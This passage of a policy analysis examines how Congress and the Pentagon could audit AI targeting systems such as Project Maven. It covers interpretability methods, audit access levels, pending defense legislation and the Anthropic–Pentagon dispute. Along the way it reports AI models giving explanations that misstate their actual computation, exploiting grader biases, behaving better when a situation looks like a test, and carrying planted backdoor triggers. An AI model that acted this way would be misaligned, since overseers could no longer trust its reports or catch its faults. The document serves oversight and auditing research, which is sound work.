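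The clearest conflict between a model's explanation and its calculation appeared when it added 36 and 59. One path through the model estimated that the answer was near 92, while another used the 6 and the 9 to compute only the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model's reply described the schoolbook method: "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens."

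This is stronger evidence than the experiments with planted hints. Those showed that the model's account left out a cause, whereas here the researchers could compare the account with at least part of the calculation. They suggest that a model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do sums separately. If so, a targeting model asked why it recommended a building might describe how a human analyst would have assessed the building.

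A medical example is closer to targeting because the model had to combine several signs. The prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, pain, a headache and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check. The model's answer was visual disturbances. The graph showed features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not name. Pregnancy contributed most to those features, followed by blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis for which they had found features. An overseer would most like to have a similar diagram for the hypothetical building, with tested contributions from the map entry, the detector's label and the trucks. But the medical example was a textbook case, and the researchers warn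 against relying on such tools in place of medical experts.

The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The method also depends on how well the replacement model imitates the original. The largest replacement for an 18-layer research model predicted the same next word as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. The corrections make the outputs match on the prompt under study, but they don't guarantee that both models reached the output in the same way.

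The method takes as given where the model draws information from, so it can't explain why the model draws on one part of a prompt rather than another. This would matter especially in a case like Minab. Suppose a prompt contained both an old database entry and a later note that the building had become a school. A graph might show that the old entry led to the recommendation, but not why the model used it instead of the note.

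The method is also slow. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, understanding a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. At two hours per recommendation, a campaign with 340 targets a day would need 680 hours of specialist work daily, and real intelligence prompts would be far longer. Tracing might be feasible for one disputed strike, but not as a routine check.

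### The search for a planted objective

All of these experiments began with behavior the researchers had chosen to study. An overseer may not know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created a similar situation in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025).

Researchers trained a language model to exploit supposed biases in the software that graded its answers. For example, it learned from invented documents that the software preferred recipes containing chocolate, and it began adding chocolate where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered what it had been trained to do. The fourth team could only submit prompts and read the answers, and it failed.

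The result favors deeper access, but it doesn't show that the other teams succeeded because they looked inside the model. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data. The training data included the documents about the biases, so a team that had it could make a lot of progress by searching the text. Only one team lacked this access, so its failure may also have been partly bad luck.

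Later work gives better evidence that the objective was visible in the activations. Lindsey and colleagues found that features related to the grading biases were active in every conversation with the model, even when the topic was unrelated. The Jacobian lens, applied to a model with the same kind of training, produced the words "reward" and "bias." In both cases the researchers knew what they had planted, which makes signs of it much easier to notice.

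A targeting system is more likely to rely too heavily on a cue, such as nearby trucks, than to have a secret objective. The Pentagon could still run the same kind of game by training a copy of a detector to rely on a planted cue and seeing which teams find it with which kinds of access. The results would be a better guide to what a real audit needs than results from chatbots.

### Whether an audit needs white-box access

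Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. They distinguish it from grey-box access, which reveals some internal information, and white-box access, which also lets auditors retrain the model. They add a category for outside-the-box access, which covers training data, documentation, source code and the developer's own test results.

Part of their argument is that the weights allow a more systematic search for failures. As in a replay, auditors can try only a small share of the possible inputs, so they can miss rare failures. With the weights, one backward pass through a detector gives the gradient for every pixel in a million-pixel picture, and software can use it to look for small changes that make the detector mark a civilian building. Estimating the same gradient from outputs, one pixel at a time, would take about a million runs.

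Explanations based only on a system's inputs and outputs often fail to identify the real causes of its behavior. Auditors who see only the final output can't study the system's components separately or tell a filter's effect from the model's. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw.

Google told European legislators in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Google's claim is fairly plausible for measuring error rates, but much less so for finding out why a targeting system marked a particular building.

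*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more careful case for black-box audits. It treats black-box access as the minimum an audit should have and leaves open when auditors need more. Black-box tests observe a system's behavior directly instead of inferring it from the internals, and they carry less risk than deeper access. They also work on any model. When the Pentagon replaced Claude in Maven, testers could have given the new models the same test cases the next day. Probes, autoencoders and replacement models built for Claude would not have worked on the new models, and somebody would have had to train new tools.

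According to the same work, black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. That is true only to the extent that the test resembles practice. When Anthropic evaluated its own models with the Jacobian lens, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the activations during tests. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed those representations, the models sometimes showed malicious behavior that had been absent before. If a model behaves better when a situation looks staged, its error rate in an exercise could be lower than in real use. Nanda cautions that suppressing a word also makes the model less likely to write it, which could itself change its later behavior, but he still thinks there is probably a real effect.

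Methods for examining a model's internals are too weak to support the strongest version of the argument for using them. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the tools are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models is an unsolved problem. A year later, Lindsey and colleagues warned that their method would very likely miss the computation that mattered for safety, so an audit that found nothing would provide only modest reassurance.

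For auditing AI targeting, black-box tests are better than white-box tests for measuring error rates and comparing models. Replay can answer many questions about the inputs to a single strike. White-box access is most valuable when investigators want to remove a concept they can't cleanly edit out of a picture, or need ideas about causes nobody suspected. Outside-the-box access may be just as valuable for image detectors. If nearly every barracks in the training data has trucks beside it, a search of the training labels could reveal the problem before anyone runs a probe.

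### Which questions need a full account

GAO could give a full account of the Patriot failure, but no one can do the same for an error by a modern detector or language model. Some questions about a model's internal reasoning don't require a full account:

| Question | Test | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Do the activations distinguish buildings with trucks nearby? | Train a probe and check it on new pictures | Whether the detector uses the difference |
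| Would this mark disappear without the trucks representation? | Remove it, and make random changes of the same size for comparison | What else contributed to the mark |
| In what share of marks does the trucks representation make the difference? | Repeat the removal on a random sample of marks | Whether the share is the same in other places |
| Does the model use "army base" as a step between the map entry and its recommendation? | Swap that representation for another and see whether the recommendation changes as predicted | What other routes lead to the recommendation |

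Investigators can answer these questions with ordinary experimental evidence, without understanding the rest of the model. Other specialists can repeat the experiments.

These experiments examine internal reasoning in the literal sense, because they change the model's computation and measure what follows. If a committee wants to know whether trucks next to a building led the detector to mark it, a complete description of how the detector finds edges and shadows wouldn't improve the answer much. A critic could object that a few tested causes are too small a part of the computation to count as examining the model's reasoning, which is fair when someone presents those causes as the whole explanation.

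Partial understanding of a model cannot establish that it only, never or always does something. Investigators can show that the trucks contributed, but to show that nothing else did, they would have to rule out every other cause, including causes they have not identified. They can also find cases where the detector marks a school because of nearby trucks, but experiments on individual cases cannot prove that it will never do so in a new city. Testers can estimate how often this happens in conditions like those of the test. A guarantee for all conditions would require a complete account of how the detector works, or a simpler system that can be fully explained.

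Examiners can at least discover that their list of causes is incomplete. If they remove the barracks-like appearance, the map entry and the trucks, and the system still marks the building, something else must be involved.

The best available answer for the hypothetical building would combine several kinds of evidence. The log shows that the map entry reached the language model but not the detector. A probe finds a representation of the trucks in the detector's activations. Removing that representation lowers the detector's score from 0.73 to 0.31, while random changes of the same size to the activations leave the score above 0.7. The investigators can then tell a committee that the detector would not have marked this building without its representation of the trucks. They can't say the trucks were the only cause, because the detector may also have needed the building's long, low shape.

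Investigators could extend the result to other buildings by making the same change for 1,000 past marks. If 100 of the marks disappear, the detector depended on the trucks in those cases, and investigators could check what those 100 buildings were. The committee would then have an error rate for marks that depend on trucks, without needing to know how the detector combines the trucks with everything else.

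## What current rules and pending bills require

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, Directive 3000.09, was first issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. The 2023 version calls for technology and data sources that are transparent to, auditable by and explainable by "relevant personnel," who work for the Pentagon. It doesn't define "explainable," so a heat map or a chatbot's written explanation could arguably meet the requirement even if it misreports what caused the output.

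### Rules in force

The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once someone activates them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected. New autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding, but semi-autonomous weapons don't. The directive doesn't cover systems that aren't weapons. Maven finds and ranks targets but doesn't fire at them, so the Pentagon can reasonably argue that the explainability rule doesn't apply to it.

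The Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, cover Maven. The traceability principle calls for relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how the department develops and operates it. It also calls for transparent and auditable methods, data sources and documentation. A committee could quote the principle at a hearing to argue for better decision logs, but a command that ignores it faces no automatic consequence.

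The secretary can change or waive both policies. Congress has so far mostly responded by requiring notice:

- Section 251 of the NDAA for fiscal year 2024 gives the department 30 days to tell the defense committees about any change to the directive.
- Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.
- Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires notice when the department waives the directive.

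Under these provisions, Congress learns about decisions to approve or exempt weapons, but little about how a weapon's software produces its outputs. The provisions probably don't cover a platform that only recommends targets.

The 2026 act also created two bodies of Pentagon officials: a team to write a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 (Section 1533), and a steering committee to prepare the department for much more capable AI (Section 1535). The assessment team matters more for Maven because its framework could require testers to examine a model's weights and activations, or only to measure its error rates. The law largely leaves that choice to the department.

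Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 makes speed the priority. It requires officials to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release and to put "any lawful use" terms into AI contracts. It also creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. In principle, the board could waive the directive, although the department would then have to notify Congress. Trump had revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office, but this changed little for targeting because the civilian agency rules that followed from the order exempted most national security systems.

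### The six Senate bills

In May and June 2026, senators introduced six bills that would put some of these policies into law, making them harder for a secretary to waive.

Most of the bills require testing. Chris Coons and Jack Reed's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act* calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, but Just Security points out that such broad provisions don't specify a benchmark. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* requires tests with "realistic civilian presence, activities, actions, and reactions." This condition is useful because a detector that performs well on an empty tank range may do much worse in a town. Only Slotkin's bill sets a benchmark to beat, the error rate of trained human operators.

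Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* would make the Pentagon keep records of targeting decisions. Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* would require logs sufficient for "oversight, investigation, and after-action review." Schiff's bill would require logs of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions." Neither Schiff's bill nor Gillibrand's mentions the model version, the score threshold or the date of a map entry, so the Pentagon would have to decide whether a sufficient log includes them.

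Schiff's bill would require technology to be "explainable to the greatest extent possible" to Pentagon staff with the necessary clearance. Gillibrand's bill has a similar clause for certain weapons, limited by what is practicable and by military necessity. Another clause in her bill comes closest to covering internal reasoning. It would require that whoever is accountable for a high-consequence use of AI can get the information needed to understand the basis for a system's important outputs and recommendations, as far as technically feasible. That duty would grow as methods for examining models improve, but the Pentagon would judge what is feasible.

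Whether these clauses would apply to Maven depends on the bill. Gillibrand's definition of high-consequence AI includes software that recommends targets for lethal operations, which covers Maven. Her bill would also require the Pentagon to give Congress a summary of a system's testing 15 days before deployment, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. But the summary is required only for the first deployment of a category of application. The military already uses AI to recommend targets, and replacing Claude with Grok wouldn't create a new category, so Congress might never get a summary for Maven.

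Schiff's bill exempts systems whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets from its sections on records and explanations, but not from its section on testing. A detector that only draws boxes around buildings could arguably qualify. The bill would then require testing the detector but not keeping a record of why it marked a particular building. Like the directive, the bill also has a separate exemption for systems that aren't weapons.

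Schiff's bill would otherwise give Congress the most information. Every six months, the intelligence, armed services and judiciary committees of both chambers would get after-action reports on significant uses of AI, with a detailed account of incidents that killed or injured civilians. The secretary would also have to attest in writing which systems comply with the law and stop using any he can't attest to. A yearly report would identify gaps in the equipment needed for "traceability, auditability, risk analysis, and forensics." A committee could learn from it whether the Pentagon can reconstruct a strike.

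Kelly and Tom Cotton's *Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act* would require the Pentagon to study how AI affects the skills and performance of its staff, and when it makes them better or worse at their jobs. The study would produce none of the four kinds of evidence about a model, but it would help Congress judge whether a person's approval is a real check, as most of the other bills assume.

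### The House and Senate defense bills

The six bills would most likely become law through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027. The committee versions, both dated June 15, 2026, are the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) and the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026).

In July, Just Security expected both chambers to pass their versions of the bill within a week. Negotiators then write a compromise and can change or drop any clause. The compromise usually comes to a vote in December or January. If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, it lapses and Congress has to start again.

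The main Senate provision, section 1647, draws on Coons and Reed's bill. It would require review before development and before fielding, realistic testing, and records that allow a review after an attack. The Pentagon would also have to watch for changes in the operational environment or the data that could make a system fail. Such changes, known as distribution shift, could plausibly include a map database going out of date.

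The Pentagon would have to set up a central repository of incidents, modeled on aviation safety reporting. It would include cases in which a system picked a target inconsistent with the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked the target. But the section doesn't require the Pentagon to show the repository to Congress. The defense committees would get an annual report on "the administration of this section," but the section doesn't specify what the report must contain.

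It isn't clear whether section 1647 covers the software that first proposes a target. The section applies to AI that supports confirming a target, deciding to engage it, acquiring it during an attack and working out how to hit it. It doesn't list finding and nominating possible targets, which the military calls *target development*. Another clause exempts "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems." The Pentagon's lawyers could argue that this clause exempts Maven, and a committee's lawyers could reply that the section elsewhere expressly covers AI used in lethal targeting. Congress could settle the question in advance by adding a sentence to the section.

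Section 1524 of the House bill would require the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 and related policies within a year to cover AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about the use of force. The section lists target development as an example, so Maven would plainly be covered. The bill leaves nearly all of the policy's content to the Pentagon. The policy must include "appropriate requirements for auditability, traceability, and accountability," but the department would decide what is appropriate. Every six months through 2032, the defense committees would learn which systems the department had reviewed and whether it had approved, restricted or suspended them.

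A compromise could combine the House's scope with the Senate's record-keeping requirement. Records would then be required when a detector first flags a building, as well as for the later decision to strike it.

The Senate section's full list of testing requirements applies only to "Level 2" systems, a limit that would matter in a war like the one in Iran. A weapon is Level 2 if its failure would pose a moderate to high risk to human life, while other AI is Level 2 if it uses certain private data or if its failure would severely affect the department's ability to perform the system's mission. If a detector marks the missile launchers it was meant to find but also marks three schools, the department could say that the mission succeeded.

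Under the Senate bill, each approval is valid for three years and also covers any "substantially similar variant," a term the section doesn't define. In 2026 the Pentagon replaced the language models in Maven within months. If officials treated the new model as a variant of the old one, nobody would have to review it, although its error rate might be quite different. Schiff's bill handles this better because it requires a new review when a variant's algorithms differ materially from the approved ones, at least for the weapons that need advance review.

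The section also contains a rule of interpretation that nothing in it should prevent the rapid deployment of AI in a crisis or war. A court or inspector general might read this as a general reminder, but a commander in the first days of a campaign might read it as permission to skip the review.

The remaining provisions are narrower. According to Just Security, section 1653 of the Senate bill calls for regulations that keep the use of force under an accountable human chain of command. Such regulations could help establish whom to question after a strike, but not why the software proposed the target. Section 1502 of the House bill would create a program for reporting incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems. Section 1649 of the Senate bill would require an assessment much like the one Kelly and Cotton proposed, starting by August 2027.

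The Senate bill keeps Slotkin's prohibition but omits the waiver that contained her error-rate test. The omission makes the prohibition stricter, but it also removes the only numerical benchmark in any of the six bills. Section 1647 directs the secretary to "take deliberate steps to ensure accuracy" but does not specify a required level of accuracy.

### What "decision logic," "understand" and "explainable" mean

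Schiff's bill and section 1647 both require records of a system's "decision logic," but neither defines the term. It fits older software well. In a missile-defense system, the decision logic might be a rule to fire if an object is moving faster than a certain speed and heading for a defended area. Engineers can print the rule and the measurements, which together explain the decision completely.

Both bills also call for attention to changes in a system's "state transition matrix." This table lists the system's modes, such as searching, tracking or firing, and the events that switch it between them. A targeting platform may well have such a table, but it doesn't contain what a neural network learned about barracks.

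For the hypothetical building, the Pentagon could record any of the following as decision logic:

1. The detector's score was 0.73 and the threshold was 0.5.
2. The detector marked the building, and the platform's rules put marked buildings with a military map entry on the list.
3. The language model wrote that the building resembled a barracks and had army trucks next to it.
4. Removing the detector's representation of the trucks lowered its score from 0.73 to 0.31.

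The first two are ordinary log entries that give the rule but not the reason for the score. The third is an explanation that may not match the model's actual reasoning. Only the fourth is evidence about that internal reasoning, and it won't appear in a log unless someone runs an experiment to produce it. The Pentagon could plausibly comply with either bill by recording only the first.

"Understand" also has several meanings. Section 1647 requires that operators get enough information about a system's status and decision logic to "understand, oversee, and exercise functional control over system behavior," though only to the maximum extent practicable. A driver can understand a car in this sense without knowing how the engine works. The section also requires commanders to understand the "operational context" of a weapon, which mostly takes training. It copies the opening of the Pentagon's traceability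 principle, which covers appropriate understanding of the technology, but omits the second half, which covers transparent and auditable methods. Gillibrand's phrase "the basis for significant system outputs" is more demanding than these because it concerns particular recommendations.

The directive and the bills by Schiff and Gillibrand use the word "explainable", but none of them defines it or includes a test of whether an explanation matches the system's actual reasoning. Sections 1647 and 1524 don't use the word. Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The department could comply even if it removed the existing explainability requirement, as long as the new version addressed auditability and traceability.

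Congress could improve the wording without defining "explanation." It could require that any reason the Pentagon gives for a targeting system's recommendation be tested by changing the supposed cause and recording whether the recommendation changes too. The Pentagon could test a random sample of recommendations to keep costs down.

### Who would receive what

| Provision | Kind of evidence | Who receives it | What Congress receives |
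|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Test results, explanations | Pentagon reviewers and operators | Notice of changes and waivers |
| Coons and Reed | Test results | Pentagon officials | Notice of some exempted systems, with a chance to object |
| Slotkin, waiver test | Error rates | The defense secretary | Test results showing that the system is no worse than people |
| Schiff, sections 3 and 9 | Records, explanations | Cleared Pentagon staff | After-action reports and a list of systems that don't comply |
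| Gillibrand, section 3 | Test results, logs | The approving official and later investigators | A summary of the testing |
| Gillibrand, section 4 | Explanations, where feasible | The accountable decision-maker | Nothing under this section |
| Senate section 1647 | Test results, records, information for operators | Pentagon reviewers and operators | An annual report with unspecified contents |
| House section 1524 | Test results, records | Pentagon officials | A list of reviewed systems and the outcomes |

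None of these provisions requires anyone to examine a model's weights or activations. Section 1634 of the Senate bill mentions weights, but its purpose is to protect them from theft. It would apply to contractors with AI contracts worth at least $100 million that have either spent at least $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that has. These contractors would have to report how they guard the weights and who has access to them. The section also provides for voluntary guidance that identifies jobs with access to "model weights, model internals" and other sensitive assets.

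If someone stole the weights of a model in Maven and the theft posed an acute risk to national security, the contractor would have 72 hours to tell the secretary, who would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. Congress would have no similar right to have the weights examined or to learn what an examination found.

Contractors would also have to report "materially concerning model behavior," including deception and evasion of safeguards. A company might discover such behavior by looking at activations, as Anthropic's researchers did when they found signs that models recognized tests, and its report would then contain evidence from inside the model. But companies would have to report only what they happen to find, and a detector's overreliance on parked trucks might not have to be reported, because it isn't deception.

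A few clauses would at least allow an internal examination. Section 1647 has testers use "the best means and methods available to the Department" to check that critical safety features haven't degraded. If the Pentagon developed good probes for its detectors, that wording could cover them. Gillibrand's clause about the basis for an output could cover them too. In both cases, Pentagon officials would choose the method and see the results.

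### Speed and missed opportunities

Supporters of looser rules argue that delay also does harm. Section 1647 itself states a policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities to the extent practicable." The goal of Section 1523 of the House bill, like that of Hegseth's strategy, is to make new AI systems available on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. Developers now release models so often that a model could pass a one-year review just as its developer stops supporting it.

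Slow approval can also harm civilians. Suppose the current detector wrongly marks 5 percent of civilian buildings and a new one wrongly marks 2 percent. If the military keeps using the current detector during the review, it will wrongly mark 300 more of every 10,000 civilian buildings it examines. After the Minab strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that flag inconsistent intelligence. A slow approval process would have delayed those repairs too.

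This is a good argument for fast testing, but not for skipping tests, because nobody knows whether the new detector is better until someone compares it with the old one. Testers who already have a large set of labeled images can run both detectors on them in a day. Exercises with real analysts take longer, and so does checking how a language model handles conflicting reports. A sensible rule might allow a new detector to be used soon after the image test and set a deadline for the slower tests.

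The 30-day plan could improve traceability because it includes a registry of each system's version history and performance, which investigators would need to replay a strike. The registry covers platforms that serve many parts of the department rather than "a single program, system, or mission application." People across the military use Maven, but it has one main purpose, so the department could either include it in the registry or leave it out.

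### Approval inside the Pentagon

The main objection to both defense bills is that the people who approve a system work for the department that wants to use it. Under section 1647, the under secretary for research and engineering, or anyone else the secretary designates, verifies that a system meets the requirements. Since August 2025, that under secretary has also overseen the chief digital and AI office, which promotes the use of AI across the department. An official responsible for getting new models into service within 30 days would also decide whether they were ready.

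The current directive divides this authority among the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and a third official, who must approve jointly. Schiff's bill would keep this rule. Section 1647 would let one official approve alone after consulting the vice chairman, with no role for the policy office. Because that office oversees the Pentagon's work on civilian harm, the change would remove a reviewer with a particular reason to ask about schools and hospitals. Requiring one signature instead of three would also make reviews quicker.

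Section 1647 would assign testing to a more independent official, the director of operational test and evaluation, who by law reports to Congress as well as the secretary. The director's yearly report could give committees error rates, which the rest of the section doesn't require. But Hegseth cut the office's staff by about half in May 2025, and the bill would add every covered AI system to its workload.

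Defenders of internal approval can argue that commanders need one clear decision, that targeting data is highly classified, and that Congress has never approved ordinary weapons one by one on technical grounds. These are good reasons to leave the final decision with the department, but they don't justify letting only the department see the evidence behind it.

Two of the Senate bills would let Congress block some systems. The Coons and Reed bill would exempt certain weapons from review if the secretary found them safer and more reliable than the alternatives, unless Congress objected after being notified. Gillibrand's bill would require a vote of both chambers before the Pentagon could field an autonomous weapon outside her list of exceptions. Section 1647 contains neither procedure. A vote on autonomous weapons also wouldn't cover a platform that makes recommendations for a person to approve.

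Before a vote under Gillibrand's bill, the Pentagon would send the armed services committees a classified annex. The annex would have to explain why the mission needs the weapon, where and against what the military would use it, how it complies with the law of war, how the Pentagon would limit the risks, and what part human judgment would play. It wouldn't have to include test results.

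## Who could examine a model on behalf of Congress

No organization currently has everything it would need to examine the inside of a targeting model for Congress. Developers employ many of the specialists, the military holds the classified inputs, and the bodies that report to Congress have mostly audited plans and contracts.

### What an examination needs

To find out how many of a detector's marks depend on trucks parked nearby, a committee's examiners need the exact weights that the military used, because another version may represent trucks differently or ignore them. They can confirm the version by computing a hash of the weights file and comparing it with the hash in the strike log, if the log has one. They also need the surrounding software, including the score threshold and the database lookups, and the images that the detector actually received.

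Those images are classified, so the examiners can't take them to a university laboratory. They have to bring their tools onto the classified network, where the model already runs.

The computing power examiners need depends on the model. A detector with 50 million weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 100 megabytes and can run on a laptop. A language model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes, so one copy needs a server full of specialized chips. If it has 100 layers with 16,000 activations each, saving all of them for a single 10,000-token prompt takes another 32 gigabytes, which is manageable for a few hundred cases. Training a replacement model, as Anthropic did to trace computations, takes far more computing power, and the examiners might have to compete with military operations for the chips.

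For a closed language model in Maven, the parts are scattered:

| What examiners need | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Exact weights | The developer, and whoever runs the model on the classified network |
| Surrounding software | Palantir |
| Operational inputs and logs | Military commands and intelligence agencies, if they kept them |
| Specialists in model internals | Mainly AI developers and universities, where most people have no clearance |
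| Computing power on a classified network | The Pentagon and its cloud providers |
| The right to report to Congress | GAO, inspectors general and the Pentagon's operational test office |

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon could see

Court filings from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon give the most detailed public account of what a developer can see once the military has its model. Claude became available in late 2024 on a Palantir platform cleared for data up to "secret," according to Scientific American. The Pentagon later used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. In early March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop its contractual bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

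According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model, or read its prompts, after delivering it to the Pentagon or a main contractor. Claude Gov has a safeguard that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic can't see those scores either. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the other case, adds that the company can't operate or access "any classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems." That wording leaves open whether the Pentagon runs its own probes.

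Most of these claims come from Anthropic's own staff, but the government didn't rebut them. If they are true, a committee that subpoenaed Anthropic about a strike could learn how the company trained the model and how the model behaved in the company's tests, but not what an analyst asked it on the day of the strike. The risk scores might help an investigator, but the Pentagon or its contractors would have to supply them.

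Other suppliers may see more. According to OpenAI's February 2026 statement on its Pentagon agreement, the company runs the safety software itself and keeps employees with security clearances involved. The statement doesn't specify which prompts, if any, those employees can read, or whether the arrangement covers Maven.

The Pentagon's view of the model is also limited. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department and its cloud providers test each new Claude model by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this testing, so it is independent of the developer, but it needs only black-box access. The computers that run the model must hold a copy of its weights, but the company that operates them may not have permission to study the weights.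 Developers of closed models commonly forbid customers to reverse-engineer them, and the full terms for Maven aren't public. The Pentagon can examine any part of an open-weight model.

### The Pentagon's own argument about black boxes

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a memo supporting the designation that the Pentagon would have to operate a "black box" that could contain "hidden biases or backdoors." The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic, finding that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She also noted that the record contained no explanation of why the Pentagon's testing couldn't detect hidden biases.

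A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation in September by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had by then abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send altered updates. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges read this second statute as covering unreliability even without hostile intent. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

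The courts disagreed about how much a developer's influence before delivery matters legally. The appeals court's concern is fair on technical grounds, because prompt tests are a poor way to find something a developer has hidden. A backdoor might take effect only when a prompt contains a particular sequence of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²³ such sequences, so testers would almost certainly never try the right one. Anthropic researchers reported in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) that probes could flag when a planted backdoor took effect. A probe running on the classified network might therefore catch what earlier tests had missed, though a real backdoor may be harder to detect than one planted by researchers.

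If the Pentagon takes Michael's argument seriously, it has its own reason to want white-box access to every supplier's models, whether or not that supplier has quarreled with the department.

Congress learned little from the designation. One of the statutes required Hegseth to tell the relevant committees which less intrusive measures he had considered and why they wouldn't work. He sent six identical notices that left this out. The court also noted that Congress hadn't asked for more information. A law that requires an internal examination would need to specify what the report must contain, and someone in Congress would have to notice if any of that was missing.

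### Bodies that already report to Congress

GAO is the most natural choice because it works for Congress and has legal access to most agency records. It has roughly 3,500 employees, including more than 100 in a science and technology team it set up in 2019. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an accountability framework for federal agencies, lists what auditors should check under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. An auditor who applied it to Maven would request a catalog of the components, test results for each component and for the whole system, and the plans for detecting drift. These records could help distinguish a database error from a detector error, but the auditor could complete the checklist without examining any model's internal reasoning.

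GAO's published work on military AI has mainly concerned management. In 2023, for example, it found that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI and hadn't fully defined its AI workforce. GAO would probably need to hire or borrow specialists to examine a model's internals.

The Pentagon's inspector general has more than 1,700 employees and even broader access, although the defense secretary can halt an inquiry. The office has already looked at Maven once, but its *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022) covered how officials supervised the contracts rather than whether the algorithms worked.

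The director of operational test and evaluation may be the best placed inside the department to examine a model. The office is used to testing equipment under realistic conditions, already handles classified data, and published a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in December 2024. But Hegseth's order of May 2025 cut it from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. The office oversees testing for more than 200 programs, and it could hardly examine language models too without more people.

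The Pentagon's new model-assessment team will have a wider remit. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains that by January 2028 the department must assess all its major AI systems, meaning those in operational use with at least 500 users a year. Maven has over 100,000 users, so it should easily qualify, but the deadline falls almost two years after the Iran campaign began. A specialized targeting tool with 300 users would fall outside the definition, even if it influenced many strikes.

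The chief digital and AI officer, whose office promotes the technology, leads the team. Congress set no minimum standard of performance. But the department must brief the defense committees within 30 days of important milestones, and members could ask at those briefings whether the team's framework will include tests of a model's internals.

### Research centers and outside evaluators

Universities and nonprofit organizations run federally funded research centers under long-term agreements with the government. These centers include the Institute for Defense Analyses, which has long helped the operational test office analyze its results, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They employ many cleared scientists, and the government can give them proprietary data that it would keep from ordinary contractors. They probably come closest to having both the skills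 and the clearances to examine a detector.

Congress has used such a center before. The 2019 defense act called for an independent study, which RAND published as *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It concluded that methods for testing AI were nowhere near able to ensure the safety of critical systems. But the Pentagon pays for much of the centers' work and usually controls its release. Congress could pass a law directing one of them to examine Maven and send its full report to the armed services committees, without letting the Pentagon edit the findings.

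The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more direct experience with current language models. In 2025 it tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek by running the published weights on its own servers. Software agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the American models used for comparison. Although the center held DeepSeek's weights, this test compared outputs. The department described the center's evaluations as unclassified when it renamed the center in June 2025, and American developers cooperate with the center voluntarily. The center could help develop test methods, but that role doesn't give it Maven's operational data.

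Private evaluators have the skills to examine a model but usually need the developer's permission. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's raw chains of thought. METR disclosed that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published report. That requirement may not have changed any findings, but a committee shouldn't accept it from a company whose model may have contributed to a wrongful strike.

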